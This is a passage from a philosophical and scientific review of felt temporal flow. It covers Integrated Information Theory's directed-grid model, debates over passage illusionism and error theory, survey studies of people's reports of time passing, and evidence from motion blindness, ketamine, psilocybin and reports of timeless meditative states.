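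This objection has little force against the directed grid, because one brief state of the grid supports moments of every length up to the whole present. Comolatti and colleagues also suggest that grids at several levels of the brain could bind speech sounds into syllables and words, although they have calculated the structure of only one small grid. The earlier bars might also change how the third one sounds without still being part of the present, and then the grid would not need to contain them.

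Singhal and colleagues want IIT to add an axiom of time that says every experience is extended, continuous and asymmetrically directed. Tononi had argued against making time an axiom because some experiences seem timeless. Comolatti and colleagues likewise say that flow is pervasive but not essential, since people can conceive of experiences without it and some report having them in deep meditation or after taking psychedelics.

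Singhal and colleagues anticipated this reply. People who describe timeless states often say they also lacked content, structure and a point of view. If such reports are good evidence against an axiom of time, they should also count against IIT's existing axioms, one of which is that every experience has a structure. This is a fair challenge, because supporters of IIT need a reason to trust the reports about time and not the rest. People in these states might also lose the sense of succession but keep some sense of extent.

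Barrett and colleagues explain that, on IIT, a simple undirected grid supports an experience of empty space and nothing else, "not even time". If IIT adopted an axiom of time, however, such a grid could not be conscious at all. The disagreement therefore matters a great deal to IIT's foundations, but much less to its account of flow. Even if every human experience flows, directed grids could still explain why.

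### Which side does the explaining?

Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, object that IIT explains something more fundamental in terms of something less fundamental. When scientists explain water as H2O, the molecules are more fundamental than the clear liquid people already knew, and they reveal what it really is. In IIT, experience is more fundamental than physical existence, which conscious observers infer by observing and manipulating things. Yet IIT explains experience through its physical structure.

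They compare this to a flagpole and its shadow. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the other way round. If experience comes first, they think, IIT should use the structure of experience to explain why the brain has a grid. Their example is the grid for space, but the argument also applies to time. Comolatti and colleagues did start from flow and infer what wiring it would require, but this doesn't yet explain the wiring, just as inferring a flagpole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height.

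This is a serious objection to IIT's metaphysics, but the account of flow could survive it. Signorelli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can combine IIT's methods with the ordinary view that the physical world is fundamental. The explanation would then run from the directed grid to flow, as it runs from H2O to water.

But the comparison with water also sets a high standard. Chemists can use the structure of the molecule to explain why water expands when it freezes. Comolatti and colleagues can use the structure of the grid to explain why moments are ordered, why short ones lie within longer ones and why the intervals between them have definite lengths. It is less clear that anyone could work out from the grid that moments would seem to slip away.

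### Why a directed order should feel like time

A picture of a one-way street can show a direction without seeming to flow. In *Temporal Experience*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes experienced time as both "intrinsically directed" and "in continuous flux". The directed grid clearly provides a direction, but a critic can still ask where the flux comes from.

Comolatti and colleagues would presumably reject the comparison with a one-way street, because a person sees the street in a space whose spots all overlap with themselves, and the arrows are just things in that space. In a directed grid, the moments themselves point away from themselves, and that is what their flow consists of. Comolatti and colleagues hold that the structure's meaning does not depend on anything outside the system.

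This has consequences that they don't discuss. If each unit in a directed grid received its signal from a different place on the retina instead of from a delay line, a row of lights that came on together should feel like a succession of moments. If a delay line fed an undirected grid, a tune should seem laid out in space. These consequences are hard to believe, but they make the identity claim much less empty. If researchers could gradually make the connections on both sides equally strong, and people reported that a tune gradually stopped flowing and seemed spread out, that would be very good evidence for the claim. Without such evidence, saying that a directed structure feels like time is close to a stipulation.

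A grid that never changed would be an even harder case. Singhal and colleagues quote Tononi's view that a complex can have its causal structure even when its state stays the same. If a complex with a directed grid stayed in one state for an hour, it should therefore support a feeling of flow for the whole hour. The hour would not feel long, because the present would still contain only seven instants. An extensionalist would deny that there was any experience of succession, because no states followed one another. Asking a person could not settle this, because they would have to change state to answer. Switching on D and G together is a more practical test, and it also separates the order of experience from the order of brain events.

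If directed grids exist and have the predicted effects, the match between their structure and that of experience would explain why one note seems earlier than another and why the order has a direction that space lacks. It would also explain the slipping, but only if the slipping consists entirely of these relations. Barrett and colleagues call the account a notable achievement and say that no other major theory of consciousness has an equivalent. But they write only that the directed structure can be "associated with" the experience of flow, which is a weaker claim than identity.

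### Reversing the grid

Suppose that the strong connections in the seven-unit row ran towards G instead of towards a, while sounds still arrived at G. The delay line would switch on exactly the same units as before. But causes would now lie towards a and effects towards G, so cDe would have the cause cD and the effect De:

| | Original grid | Reversed grid |
|---|---|---|
| Units on | D and G | D and G |
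| End that the structure makes the now | G | a |
| Sound at G | happening now | about 180 ms ago |
| Sound at D | about 90 ms ago | about 90 ms ago |

This follows from the model, although Comolatti and colleagues do not report the calculation. The newest sound would seem the oldest, so a listener with a long enough grid would hear the opening of Beethoven's Fifth as an E flat followed by three Gs.

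She might still say that the E flat came last. The pattern of activity in the row would be unchanged, so any brain area that used only that pattern would produce the same report. IIT would then imply that she was wrong about her experience. Its supporters could reply that the brain areas that produce her report belong to the same complex, and that their connections with the grid would also have to change. They would need to work out those connections before anyone could predict her report.

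They might instead say that G remains the now because new sounds arrive there. But the delay line is outside the complex, so the direction of flow would then depend on something outside the experience, which would contradict IIT's claim that the causal structure accounts for experience with no additional ingredients. To be consistent, they would have to say that the flow would reverse.

The reversed grid also separates the flow from the centred now. If the dense connections to action areas, which are supposed to explain the centred now, stayed at G, the listener would feel located at the end towards which moments flow. Such an experience may be possible, but it is very unlike the ordinary one, in which moments recede from where people feel they are. To match ordinary experience, the dense connections must be at the end that moments flow away from, and the model doesn't yet explain why they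 always would be.

### Whether the description was made to fit

Haun and Tononi had already used inclusion, connection and fusion to describe space, which counts against the suspicion that Comolatti and colleagues invented these properties to suit the directed grid. But Comolatti and colleagues may have described time in those terms because they already had a successful model of space. The main property they added was directedness, which corresponds neatly to the one difference in wiring they wanted to explain.

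They also had some freedom in matching the model to the description. They chose the connection strengths and activation function, and they set aside the distinctions from groups of units with gaps between them. Barrett and colleagues make the match sound neater than it is by writing, in their simplified summary, that such groups contribute nothing to the structure.

Researchers could check the match by calculating the structures of many other small networks. If a wide variety of them had all four properties, the match with the directed grid would be weak evidence that this wiring underlies flow. Signorelli and colleagues ask more generally whether a given structure of experience requires one type of network or is compatible with several.

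They also criticise IIT for relying on the introspection of a few theorists. They recommend that researchers interview many people in detail and identify features that the experiences share before looking for those features in the brain. If the initial description is wrong, they argue, neural evidence cannot correct it. They mainly discuss space, but the criticism seems stronger for time, which Comolatti and colleagues admit is harder to introspect because moments are fleeting and attention shifts at a limited speed.

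The interviewers would have to avoid leading questions. If they asked people whether each moment points away from itself, some would probably agree, whatever they had experienced. It would be better to play a short tune, ask people what they noticed about the earlier notes, and have researchers who didn't know the theory classify the answers. If people mentioned order, overlap and duration but nothing like slipping away, the directed grid might explain an experience that most people don't have.

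## Why people say that time passes

In surveys, most people agree that time seems to them to pass. They might be repeating a figure of speech or describing ordinary change in misleading words, so their agreement doesn't show that their experience presents time as passing. Philosophers were explaining such reports long before anyone checked how common they were.

### Two questions about passage

The explanations differ over whether time robustly passes and whether experience presents it as doing so:

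| | Experience presents robust passage | Experience does not present it |
|---|---|---|
| Time robustly passes | A-theorists who take experience to be accurate | no known defenders |
| Time does not robustly pass | passage illusionism | cognitive error theory; Torrengo's view |

Latham, Miller and Norton (2020) set out similar options in *An Empirical Investigation of Purported Passage Phenomenology* and know of nobody who defends the top right option.

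Many A-theorists treat experience as evidence that time passes, saying that it seems to pass because it does. Passage illusionists agree that time seems to pass but deny that the experience is accurate. Robin Le Poidevin, who rejects robust passage, says that when we watch a second hand or falling sand, we "just see time passing in front of us".

Cognitive error theorists think that experience presents only ordinary things such as change and succession, and that people wrongly believe it presents robust passage. On this view, people are mistaken about their own minds, whereas an illusion would mislead them about the world. An illusion of passage should persist in a convinced B-theorist, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to someone who has measured them. A mistaken belief might disappear once she gave up whatever had led her to it. However, Miller (2022) notes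 in *Against Passage Illusionism* that B-theorists who examine their own experience disagree about what they find.

Giuliano Torrengo holds that experience has a flowing feel which represents nothing about the world, so he doesn't have to explain how experience could present something that doesn't exist. Miller compares this feel to the blur people see when they take off their glasses, which doesn't make the world itself seem blurry. But many people conclude that time itself flows, while hardly anyone without their glasses concludes that the street has gone blurry. Torrengo could answer that people can put their glasses back on and compare, whereas they have nothing to compare the flow with if it pervades all experience, as he thinks.

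### From apparent motion to all change

L. A. Paul, a passage illusionist, starts from colour phi, in which two still spots produce what she calls "an animated qualitative change". She extends this to all change. On the B-theory, a waving arm is in one place at one time and in a slightly different place at the next. The brain therefore always receives the same kind of input as in colour phi, though usually in smaller steps, and it adds the same animation. People mistake this animated quality for the passing of time.

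Dainton similarly thinks that moving things have a dynamic look that is more than a series of static appearances, and that the perceptual system creates this look.

Colour phi, the effect Paul's explanation relies on, certainly exists, but it is an illusion because no spot moved. A waving arm does pass through the positions in between, so the animation may simply be how motion looks to creatures like us. Miller also objects that even if the animation is illusory, nothing in it singles out one time as objectively present.

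People with damage to the brain area that processes visual motion may see a series of stills, and moving objects can seem to freeze. Miller points out that time itself doesn't seem to stop for them, since they experience the object as stuck for a while. This suggests that felt flow doesn't come only from visual animation. However, these patients still hear and feel change normally, and it is controversial whether their sense of passage is affected.

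### Things that seem to last

Prosser thinks the mistake is in how people perceive things that persist. Many B-theorists believe that a banana "perdures", meaning that it has parts in time as well as in space. On this view, its green part comes earlier and its yellow part later, much as a road can be narrow in one town and wide in the next. But people see the banana as something that "endures", meaning that the whole banana exists at each moment. So the whole banana seems to change from green to yellow, which looks more dynamic than a road that widens.

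Prosser applies the same idea to the self. If a woman experiences herself as wholly present at every moment, it seems to her that she has moved through time from breakfast to lunch, or that she has stayed still while the morning went past her.

Prosser's view doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the illusion he describes is about persistence, not an objective present. This is an advantage, since he doesn't have to explain how experience could present robust passage. But some B-theorists think that things do endure. If they are right, people see the banana correctly, and Prosser would need to find the error somewhere else.

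Researchers have tested whether people's beliefs about the self are related to their beliefs about time. *Temporal Dynamism and the Persisting Stable Self* cites an unpublished study by Baron, Latham, Oh and Miller that found no association between thinking of the self as enduring and believing that time robustly passes. The paper also reports a further experiment on whether people think that some core part of them never changes. Of 330 American participants, 115 passed every check of attention and comprehension. Those who believed in an unchanging core and those who didn't agreed equally strongly that time seems to move, averaging 5.08 out of 7. Belief in an immortal soul correlated weakly (0.37) with feeling that time moves, but not with believing that it robustly passes.

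These results are evidence against the idea that people infer that time passes from their opinions about the self. They are much weaker evidence against Prosser's claim, which is about perception. If everyone perceives themselves as enduring, whatever they believe, comparing people with different beliefs won't reveal the effect of that perception.

### The continuity illusion

Gruber, Block and Montemayor (2022), in *Physical Time Within Human Time*, treat flow as an illusion of continuity. They build on the physicist James Hartle's idea of an information gathering and utilising system, or IGUS, which is anything that records its surroundings, models them and acts on the model. They propose that the human version has two experiences of each aspect of time. One agrees with physics as they understand it, and the other is an illusion that evolved because it was useful. For example:

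| | Accurate experience | Illusory experience |
|---|---|---|
| Change | realising that something has changed | seeing it change |
| Movement | realising that something is in a new place | seeing it move |
| Succession | the order of events | a feeling of one event following another |
| Self | a series of short-lived selves | one lasting self |

Their best evidence comes from flicker experiments. In one, people saw a cup for 250 ms, then a blank screen, then a different cup for 250 ms. When the blank lasted 200 ms, they had a strong impression of seeing the change happen. The impression was weaker at 1,000 ms and gone by 5,000 ms, when they realised only that the cup must have changed. In another experiment, a bed seemed to rotate between two positions, but not when the blank lasted more than about a second.

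Gruber and colleagues think that the brain fills the gaps between separate perceptions in everyday life too. They conjecture that felt flow consists of the resulting impressions of motion, change and succession, which all imply that something continues and stays the same.

Gruber and colleagues also describe a pilot study of persistence. People wearing a virtual-reality headset watched a toy dog and could switch between the present scene and a recording from, for example, 30 seconds earlier. If the dog was on the right in the recording and on the left in the present, it no longer seemed to be the same dog, because no dog could have crossed the room so fast. They take this to support the view that persistence is illusory. But it was the same toy dog throughout, so the viewers' impression of persistence was accurate, and they were mistaken when they lost it.

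The flicker experiments show that seeing a change happen differs from knowing that it has happened. It is less clear that physics makes the experience of seeing a change happen an illusion. Some theories of quantum gravity treat time as discrete, but relativity, which inspired the block universe, treats spacetime as continuous. When a real bed rotates, it does go through the positions in between.

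Arstila (2023), in *Disjoint components of manifest time*, finds the general approach promising but doubts that every experience of time has both an accurate and an illusory form. Gruber and colleagues treat judgements of how long something lasted as the accurate counterpart to impressions of how fast time went, yet there is evidence that the two vary independently. If they are not a pair, the impression of speed needs a different accurate counterpart, and it is hard to think of one. Arstila also notes that Gruber and colleagues use "illusion" in an unusual sense, for experiences of something that nobody could perceive correctly under any conditions.

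### Why would a brain represent an objective present?

Hoerl raises a similar difficulty when he asks how experience could present something that doesn't exist anywhere and may even be impossible. He calls this the intelligibility problem, and Miller develops it into an argument against passage illusionism.

Miller argues that an experience of robust passage must represent some events as objectively present and represent that status as moving on to other events. Experiencing events as happening now in the sense in which a place is "here" isn't enough, because B-theorists accept that kind of now.

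Illusions normally come from mechanisms that detect something real. People see faces in clouds because their mechanism for detecting faces sometimes responds when there is no face. But on the B-theory, robust passage has never existed, so no mechanism could have evolved to detect it.

Perhaps the brain combines several accurate representations into an inaccurate one, much as M. C. Escher's *Relativity* combines staircases that each look possible into a building that looks impossible. Miller considers the abilities that might contribute to an illusion of passage, including judging order, simultaneity and duration, perceiving change and motion, updating predictions and mentally revisiting other times. None of them represents an objective present, and she can't see how combining them would create a representation of one.

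The illusionist's other option is to say that the brain adds something it never detected. Colour may be a precedent. David Chalmers argues that the visual system detects how surfaces reflect light but represents colour as a property spread evenly over the object. Miller replies that this would at least be a useful simplification, because a surface's colour can usually be treated as its own property. She argues that representing some events as objectively present is more complicated and brings no obvious benefit. She also expects the mechanisms behind felt time to be basic enough for other animals to share, and she is confident that a dog she uses as an example doesn't represent objective presentness.

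The example of Annie the labradoodle is the weakest part of Miller's argument. If Annie sees a ball as coloured all over, she does so without the concept of an intrinsic property, so she might also experience some events as specially real without a theory of time. But Miller shows that impressions of motion and continuity do not amount to an impression of robust passage. An illusionist also has to explain where the impression of an objective present comes from, and neither Paul nor Gruber and colleagues explain this.

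### How a mistaken belief could arise

Those who deny that experience presents robust passage have to explain why people say it does. Hoerl's explanation begins with a difference between space and time. Someone looking at a statue sees it from a particular place and can imagine seeing the same side from further to the left. Hoerl argues that perception has no corresponding viewpoint in time, so the viewer doesn't see the statue as if from a particular moment.

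*Temporal Dynamism* describes how this could produce the belief. At each moment a person has certain experiences, and nothing in them marks them as belonging to one time among many, so they seem to be the only experiences there are. Then others replace them. When she notices this, she describes it as a change in what is absolutely present, which would be robust passage. But she has only had different experiences at different times, as any B-theorist would expect.

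The explanation is elegant but hard to test. *Temporal Dynamism* asks what imagining an event from another temporal viewpoint would involve. Someone can imagine the light from a new star arriving a century later, or the star's birth running backwards, but Hoerl may mean neither. The idea also fits poorly with Husserl's account of melody. If a listener hears the Gs as just past while she hears the E flat, her experience seems to have something like a viewpoint in time.

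Natalja Deng attributes much less error to people. She thinks that people experience passage only in the ordinary sense that one thing happens after another. B-theorists accept that kind of passage, so on her view the experience is accurate. She also thinks that memory contributes to the belief that time passes. Miller suggests that, on a view like Deng's, ordinary people may be describing their experience correctly when they say "time passes", and philosophers may be wrong to assume that the phrase means robust passage.

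Miller's own explanation, developed with Alex Holcombe and Andrew Latham, appeals to language and concepts. English speakers say that a birthday is approaching or that the summer flew by. People who habitually talk this way may interpret their experience of change in the same terms. They might also have an unspoken theory that time is dynamic and read it into their experience. In either case, people who talk or think about time differently should describe their experience differently, which researchers can test.

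### What people say when researchers ask

Latham, Miller and Norton ran two online experiments with 321 and 327 Americans. Participants rated statements about how time feels from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In six statements, time or the present moved or passed, as in "I can feel time passing" or "It feels like time is whizzing towards me." In four others, the person moved through time. Everyone also rated negative versions, such as "I cannot feel time passing," which the researchers scored in reverse.

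| Average agreement (4 = neutral) | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time moves | 4.74 | 4.99 |
| Time moves, negative version reversed | 4.34 | 4.06 |
| I move | 5.20 | 5.30 |
| I move, negative version reversed | 4.64 | 4.14 |

Nearly all the philosophical positions had led the researchers to expect strong and fairly uniform agreement. The researchers suggest that the experience itself, or what it indicates about the world, is ambiguous, so people can describe it either way.

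Another possible explanation is that some participants tended to agree with whatever they read, or lost track of the negatives. Someone who consistently feels time move should accept the positive statements and reject the negative ones, but the correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.17 in the first experiment and practically zero in the second. If so, we can learn rather little from the averages about how strongly anyone feels time move.

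Participants also read descriptions of two universes and chose the one more like ours. One was always a block universe. The other was dynamic. In the first experiment only the present existed in it, and in the second it grew as new events came into existence. If experience shapes people's theory of time, or their theory shapes how they describe experience, those who chose the dynamic universe should have agreed more that time seems to move, but they did not. In the first experiment, those who chose the block universe agreed slightly more with the statements overall (4.94 against 4.59), and in the second there was no significant difference. Only 213 participants in the first experiment and 164 in the second understood the descriptions well enough for this comparison, but including everyone made no difference to the main results.

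This counts against A-theorists and illusionists who think that people believe in passage because they experience it. It also counts against the version of Miller's explanation in which a dynamic theory of time influences people's descriptions, although her appeal to language could still be right.

Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2020) used simpler statements in *Exploring people's beliefs about the experience of time*. They asked 429 adults, about half online and half at public events, to rate "I feel time passing" and "I see time passing" from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 72 and 67, and the most common answer to both was 100. More than 80 per cent gave consistent answers to the positive and negative versions of the statements.

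Participants also chose the best description of what it means for time to pass. Shardlow and colleagues counted two of the options as A-theoretic. One said that things start out in the future, become present and end up in the past. The other said that which time is now changes. B-theorists could accept the remaining two options, such as "Different things happen at different times". The researchers sorted 358 of the participants into four groups:

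| | Feels or sees time passing | Does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an A-theoretic meaning | 261 (72.9%) | 18 (5.0%) |
| Chose a meaning that B-theorists accept | 73 (20.4%) | 6 (1.7%) |

The study found no link between the two answers. Of those who said they experienced time passing, 78 per cent chose an A-theoretic meaning, compared with 75 per cent of those who said they didn't. The largest group is large because both answers were popular, so its size isn't good support for the A-theorist's description of experience. However, only 24 people said they didn't experience time passing, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

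The sorting also favours the A-theory, because a B-theorist can agree that what time is now changes, if this means only that it was ten o'clock earlier and is half past one now. About 54 per cent of participants put the more clearly A-theoretic description first.

The results of the two surveys are closer than their conclusions suggest. A rating of 72 out of 100 is about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and "I can feel time passing" averaged 4.99 and then 5.32 in the American experiments. Much of the remaining difference comes from the more colourful statements, as Shardlow and colleagues suspected. Someone can feel time pass without feeling it whizz, so it is reasonable that people were less willing to say that time was whizzing towards them.

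*Temporal Dynamism* found much the same pattern with its 115 participants. They split almost evenly between a dynamic universe and a block universe, and those who chose the block universe again agreed slightly more that time seems to move (5.27 against 4.89). The paper concludes that this is awkward for A-theorists. If everyone perceives robust passage through the same basic mechanisms, A-theorists have to explain why some people don't report it and why so many don't believe in it. Illusionists who appeal to shared mechanisms also have to explain why some people don't report it.

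### The limits of questionnaires

A questionnaire can show how many people describe time as passing, how firmly they do so and what else they believe. This is useful because philosophers had mostly relied on their own impressions. But a person with an illusion of robust passage and a person who merely misdescribes her experience of change would give the same answer. Shardlow and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with both explanations.

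People may agree with a phrase about movement without revealing much about what they take to be real. A train passenger might agree that the next station feels as if it is approaching, without thinking that space has an objectively privileged "here" that moves. Researchers could ask people about such statements alongside statements about time. If people agreed with both just as readily, their agreement that time moves would be poor evidence for an experience of robust passage.

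The statements also cover the wrong timescale for theories of the specious present. *Temporal Dynamism* asks participants whether tomorrow's events feel as if they are moving towards them. Tomorrow lies outside the second or two that people experience as present, so their answers probably draw on memory, expectation and habits of speech. A person could sincerely deny that tomorrow is approaching and still hear each note of a tune recede into the past.

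Answers to more abstract questions depend heavily on wording. Norton's *Experimental Philosophy on Time* reviews studies in which about 70 per cent of people chose a dynamic universe from six options, but only about 45 per cent did when there were two options and the descriptions avoided words such as "past" and "future". In another study, about half judged that there would be time in a universe consisting of a single unchanging instant. Either many people think time requires very little, or they weren't picturing what the researchers intended.

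Norton also warns that most of the studies he reviews used Americans who regularly take paid online surveys. Speakers of other languages describe time differently. The Aymara of the Andes speak of the past as in front of them and the future as behind them, and the Yupno of Papua New Guinea place the future uphill. These are differences in direction, so they don't show that anyone lacks a sense of flow. But it would support Miller's explanation if people were more likely to agree that time moves when their language more often describes it as moving.

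### What would be left for a theory of consciousness

If passage illusionists are right, a theory of consciousness has to explain how a brain presents one time as objectively present and then presents that status as passing to another time. The theories of felt flow considered so far don't do this. The directed grid that Comolatti and colleagues propose gives moments a direction, but it doesn't represent the now as moving. Predictive accounts explain why one estimate replaces another, but replacing an estimate isn't the same as representing a change in what is objectively present.

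If error theorists are right, a theory of consciousness would only have to explain experiences of order, duration and change, and psychologists could explain the mistaken belief by studying language, memory and reasoning. There might still be a felt flow to explain, because a listener could accurately experience the Gs as getting further from the newest note without experiencing any objective change in which time is present. However, Comolatti and colleagues would then have to make sure that "slipping away" describes the experience and not the mistaken belief about it.

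Torrengo's view would suit integrated information theory best, because that theory doesn't require a feeling to represent anything outside the brain. But Torrengo thinks the flowing feel pervades all experience, including the sight of a motionless wall. Integrated information theory would therefore need a directed grid that contributes to every experience, not only to experiences of speech, music and visible motion.

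## When felt time changes or disappears

If a flowing feel pervades all experience, as Torrengo thinks, nobody has anything to compare it with. But some people say they do. After deep meditation or a psychedelic drug, they report having been fully conscious while no time seemed to pass. Patients and volunteers report other changes too, and researchers sometimes describe them all as changes in the flow of time. At least four things can change:

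- how fast time seems to go, as when an afternoon drags
- how long people judge something to have lasted, as when an hour's journey seems to have taken twenty minutes
- whether people see motion, as when a car appears in one place and then another without seeming to travel between them
- whether time seems to flow, or to have a now, at all

Someone for whom time drags still feels it pass, because time can't seem to pass slowly without seeming to pass. Studies of how fast time seems to pass, how long events seem to last, or how people see motion are therefore at best indirect evidence about felt flow.

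### Speed and duration

Studies that Arstila cites suggest that people judge how fast time passes separately from how long something lasts, contrary to Bellingrath's assumption. Droit-Volet and Wearden reached this conclusion in 2016 by questioning people during their daily lives, and Jording and colleagues separated the two judgments in 2022 by varying the intensity of an ongoing visual change. So a theory that explains why people misjudge the length of a minute may not explain why it seemed to pass quickly.

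People can also misjudge a duration while experiencing succession normally. Merino-Rajme (2022), in *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, describes a commuter who listens to an hour-long song and arrives feeling that only twenty minutes have passed. Psychologists usually explain such cases with an internal clock whose ticks pass through a gate to a counter. When people attend to something other than time, the gate narrows and fewer ticks reach the counter. Merino-Rajme objects that someone following a song's rhythm and tempo is attending to time, so the gate should open wider. She suggests that the absorbed listener tracks the song on a separate mental timeline, and that little of its duration is added to the timeline of the journey.

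A defender of the clock could reply that following a rhythm differs from monitoring how long a journey takes, which seems right. The song doesn't sound three times too fast on either account.

Psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, can affect both how long people judge something to last and their sense of time. *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception* summarises a 2007 experiment in which Wittmann and colleagues gave it to 12 volunteers. Ninety minutes after the higher dose, when the volunteers tried to reproduce sounds lasting about four seconds or more, they made them too short. They also had trouble keeping time with beats two or four seconds apart, and reported that their sense of time had changed. These reports correlated with performance on a working memory test, but there was only a statistical trend linking them to the shortened reproductions.

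### A woman who could not see movement

In 1980 a neurologist asked the psychologist Zihl to examine a 43-year-old woman, now known as LM, who had suffered bleeding on both sides of her brain. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* reports her description of people and cars that were "suddenly here and then there, but disappear in between". Liquids looked frozen, so she had trouble pouring tea. She also found conversation unpleasant because people's lips seemed to jump up and down.

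In *Selective disturbance of movement vision after bilateral brain damage*, Zihl, Von Cramon and Mai (1983) found that their patient could see some movement in the centre of her vision if it was slower than 10 degrees per second. She saw no movement in depth and no apparent motion between flashes. Yet she could locate objects, judge which of two visual stimuli came first and detect flicker normally.

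This supports Arstila's view that separate mechanisms produce the experiences of motion and succession. It is also a problem for the view that seeing motion is just experiencing an object at successive places within one specious present, because LM could perceive both places and order. A defender could answer that things disappeared between places, so her specious present may have contained too few positions for her to experience motion.

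LM's case is weaker evidence about flow. Her complaint that most events were much too fast for her fits Miller's point that time itself doesn't seem to stop for such patients. In 1918 Goldstein and Gelb described a man who saw no movement but felt it normally on his skin. Motion therefore seems to be one content of experience that can disappear while others remain. LM still experienced order, so her case doesn't threaten the view that time is essential to consciousness. It doesn't count against Hohwy's predictive account either, because people kept turning up where LM didn't expect them, which might have made her brain distrust the present even more.

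### Ketamine and elapsed time

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that distorts perception at lower doses. In *Ketamine perturbs perception of the flow of time in healthy volunteers*, Coull, Morgan and colleagues (2011) tested 13 people, once on ketamine and once on a placebo. In one task, 12 of them saw two purple patches, each lasting between about 0.5 and 1.6 seconds, and said whether the second lasted for a longer, shorter or equal time. In a matching task, they compared the patches' colours. The colours flickered, so people had to keep watching and work out an average. Ketamine made them less accurate about duration but not about colour, although colour was the harder task, so a general failure of attention or working memory is an unlikely explanation.

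In another task, 11 volunteers pressed a button when a target appeared, either 750 or 1,500 ms after a cue. A target that hasn't appeared by 750 ms must be coming at 1,500 ms, so people normally respond faster to late ones. Ketamine reduced this advantage, but had no such effect when the cue indicated which delay to expect. Coull and colleagues conclude that the drug made people less able to use the passage of time itself to make predictions.

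The "flow of time" in their title is therefore mostly elapsed time. To measure how time felt, they asked whether things seemed to be moving in slow motion, whether the experience seemed to last longer than expected and whether things were happening very quickly. They averaged the answers, so a high score could mean that time seemed slow or that it seemed fast. They didn't ask whether time still seemed to pass.

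Even so, the button task comes close to the test Hohwy's account needs. He and his colleagues trace flow to the brain's expectation that the present state of affairs won't last, and ketamine seems to have weakened that kind of expectation. If they are right, the volunteers who lost most of their advantage with late targets should also report the weakest flow, even if they judged durations as well as everyone else. Researchers would have to ask about flow directly and test many more than 11 people.

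Some people report more drastic effects. According to *Effects of ketamine optical isomers, psilocybin, psilocin and norpsilocin on time estimation*, ketamine usually seems to slow time, though for some volunteers it speeds time up. *This Is Something That Changed My Life*, a study of patients who took ketamine in a trial for alcohol problems, describes some who lost their ordinary sense of time and others who feared the experience would last for ever. The latter presumably still had a sense of time, since they could imagine the experience continuing.

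### Schizophrenia and depression

People with schizophrenia are less accurate than others at estimating durations, from under a second to hours. Coull and colleagues note that some studies found overestimates and others underestimates. They suggest that patients may not process the beginning, middle and end of an event in the right order, which would make its length hard to judge. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a brain could scramble the order of events without losing the impression that they pass.

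In interviews, patients also say that time slows down or speeds up, or that events seem to have "already happened". The last is most relevant to theories of the specious present, because it concerns whether an event seems present or past, not how long it seems to last. A retentional theory could say that the brain represents a current event as past. A predictive theory might say that the brain treats an event it expected as one it has already registered. However, the interviews don't show that either happens, and antipsychotic medication may affect patients' timing.

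Depressed people often say that time has slowed, and some say it has stopped. In one study, though, they rated its speed much as other people did. Neither depression nor schizophrenia is a clear case of consciousness without time. At most, schizophrenia shows that a person can be conscious while time seems badly disordered, and theorists who think time is essential to consciousness can accept this.

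### Reports of timelessness

In *Experiencing timelessness and the phenomenology of temporal flow*, Gładziejewski distinguishes two kinds of timeless experience. In one, the "no-passage" experience, time seems to stand still. The physicist Rovelli recalled having such an experience during a psychedelic trip: "Things were happening in my mind but the clock was not going ahead."

In an "eternity" experience, all times seem to exist together and none seems to be the present. Christopher Mayhew, who took mescaline, compared it to runway lights, which flash past one by one during take-off but are all visible together from the air. Events at two o'clock and at three o'clock seemed to him to exist simultaneously.

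In this report's terms, the no-passage experience lacks felt flow and the eternity experience lacks a centred now. According to an online index of psychedelic effects, some people feel that all moments are equally real and that time still flows in one direction. This is only anecdotal evidence that the centred now can disappear without the flow. Gładziejewski accepts that existing questionnaires can't reliably distinguish no-passage experiences from eternity experiences.

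### The contrast argument

Gładziejewski uses these reports to argue against philosophers who can find no flow in their own experience:

1. In some conscious states, people have no sense that time is passing.
2. These states differ from ordinary experience in that respect, and not just because they contain less change or motion.
3. Ordinary experience therefore includes a sense of time passing.

The argument needs the second step because an error theorist could say that a person in deep meditation notices less change. Gładziejewski replies that people can experience change during timeless states. He cites a meditator who watched tall grass moving in the wind and felt that there was no past or future, only an "ungraspable now". But the meditator also said that the movement showed the nature of time, so it isn't clear that the report describes time as having stopped passing. Rovelli's report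 fits the argument better, because he says that things were happening but time wasn't passing.

An error theorist could still say that people in these states just stop thinking about other times. One person in Gładziejewski's collection, for example, describes having no chance of drifting off into the past or future. Someone who stops remembering and planning might well say that time has disappeared, even if each sound still seems to follow the one before. Timeless states also often involve losing the sense of self. Gładziejewski admits that there may be no state that differs from ordinary experience only in lacking flow.

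Everyone who describes a timeless state does so afterwards, from memory. It is puzzling how anyone could remember a timeless, selfless state as something that happened to them at a particular time. Gładziejewski suggests that memory may preserve the gist of the experience and connect it to the person's life only later. This is plausible, but it would mean that the person's description is partly formed after their ordinary sense of time has returned. Questionnaires may also influence the description, since a common one includes a direct question about whether people had an "experience of timelessness". More detailed interviews may help. In *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations* (2024), changes in meditators' brain activity correlated with what they said in such interviews but not with standard self-reports.

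The argument makes it likely that timeless states lack something that ordinary experience contains. It doesn't yet show that the missing element is the sense of each moment slipping into the past, and Gładziejewski doesn't claim that the missing element is an experience of robust passage.

### Experience and belief

Gładziejewski also thinks that felt flow helps explain why people believe time passes. If so, people who have had timeless experiences should be more inclined to believe that time doesn't pass. Mystics have often called time unreal. A 2021 study found that psychedelics can change people's metaphysical beliefs, but it did not measure beliefs about time.

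*Non-Dynamism and Temporal Disturbances* casts some doubt on a close link between experience and belief. It reports two online studies in which participants chose whether our universe is more like a dynamic universe or a block universe. In the first, 260 people also completed a depression questionnaire. In the second, 250 completed a questionnaire about schizotypy, a set of traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. The dynamic universe was the choice of 65 per cent in the first study and 67 per cent in the second, and neither depression nor schizotypy scores predicted the choice.

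The paper mainly argues against the idea that people experience passage, or believe they do, because they already believe that time passes. It argues that this can't be the whole explanation if many people with vivid experiences of time don't hold that belief. But neither study included questions about how time felt to participants. The paper infers from earlier research that people with high scores experience passage or believe they do. Even if that is right, depression and schizotypy mostly affect how fast time seems to go, and someone for whom time seems slow has no obvious reason to believe in a block universe.

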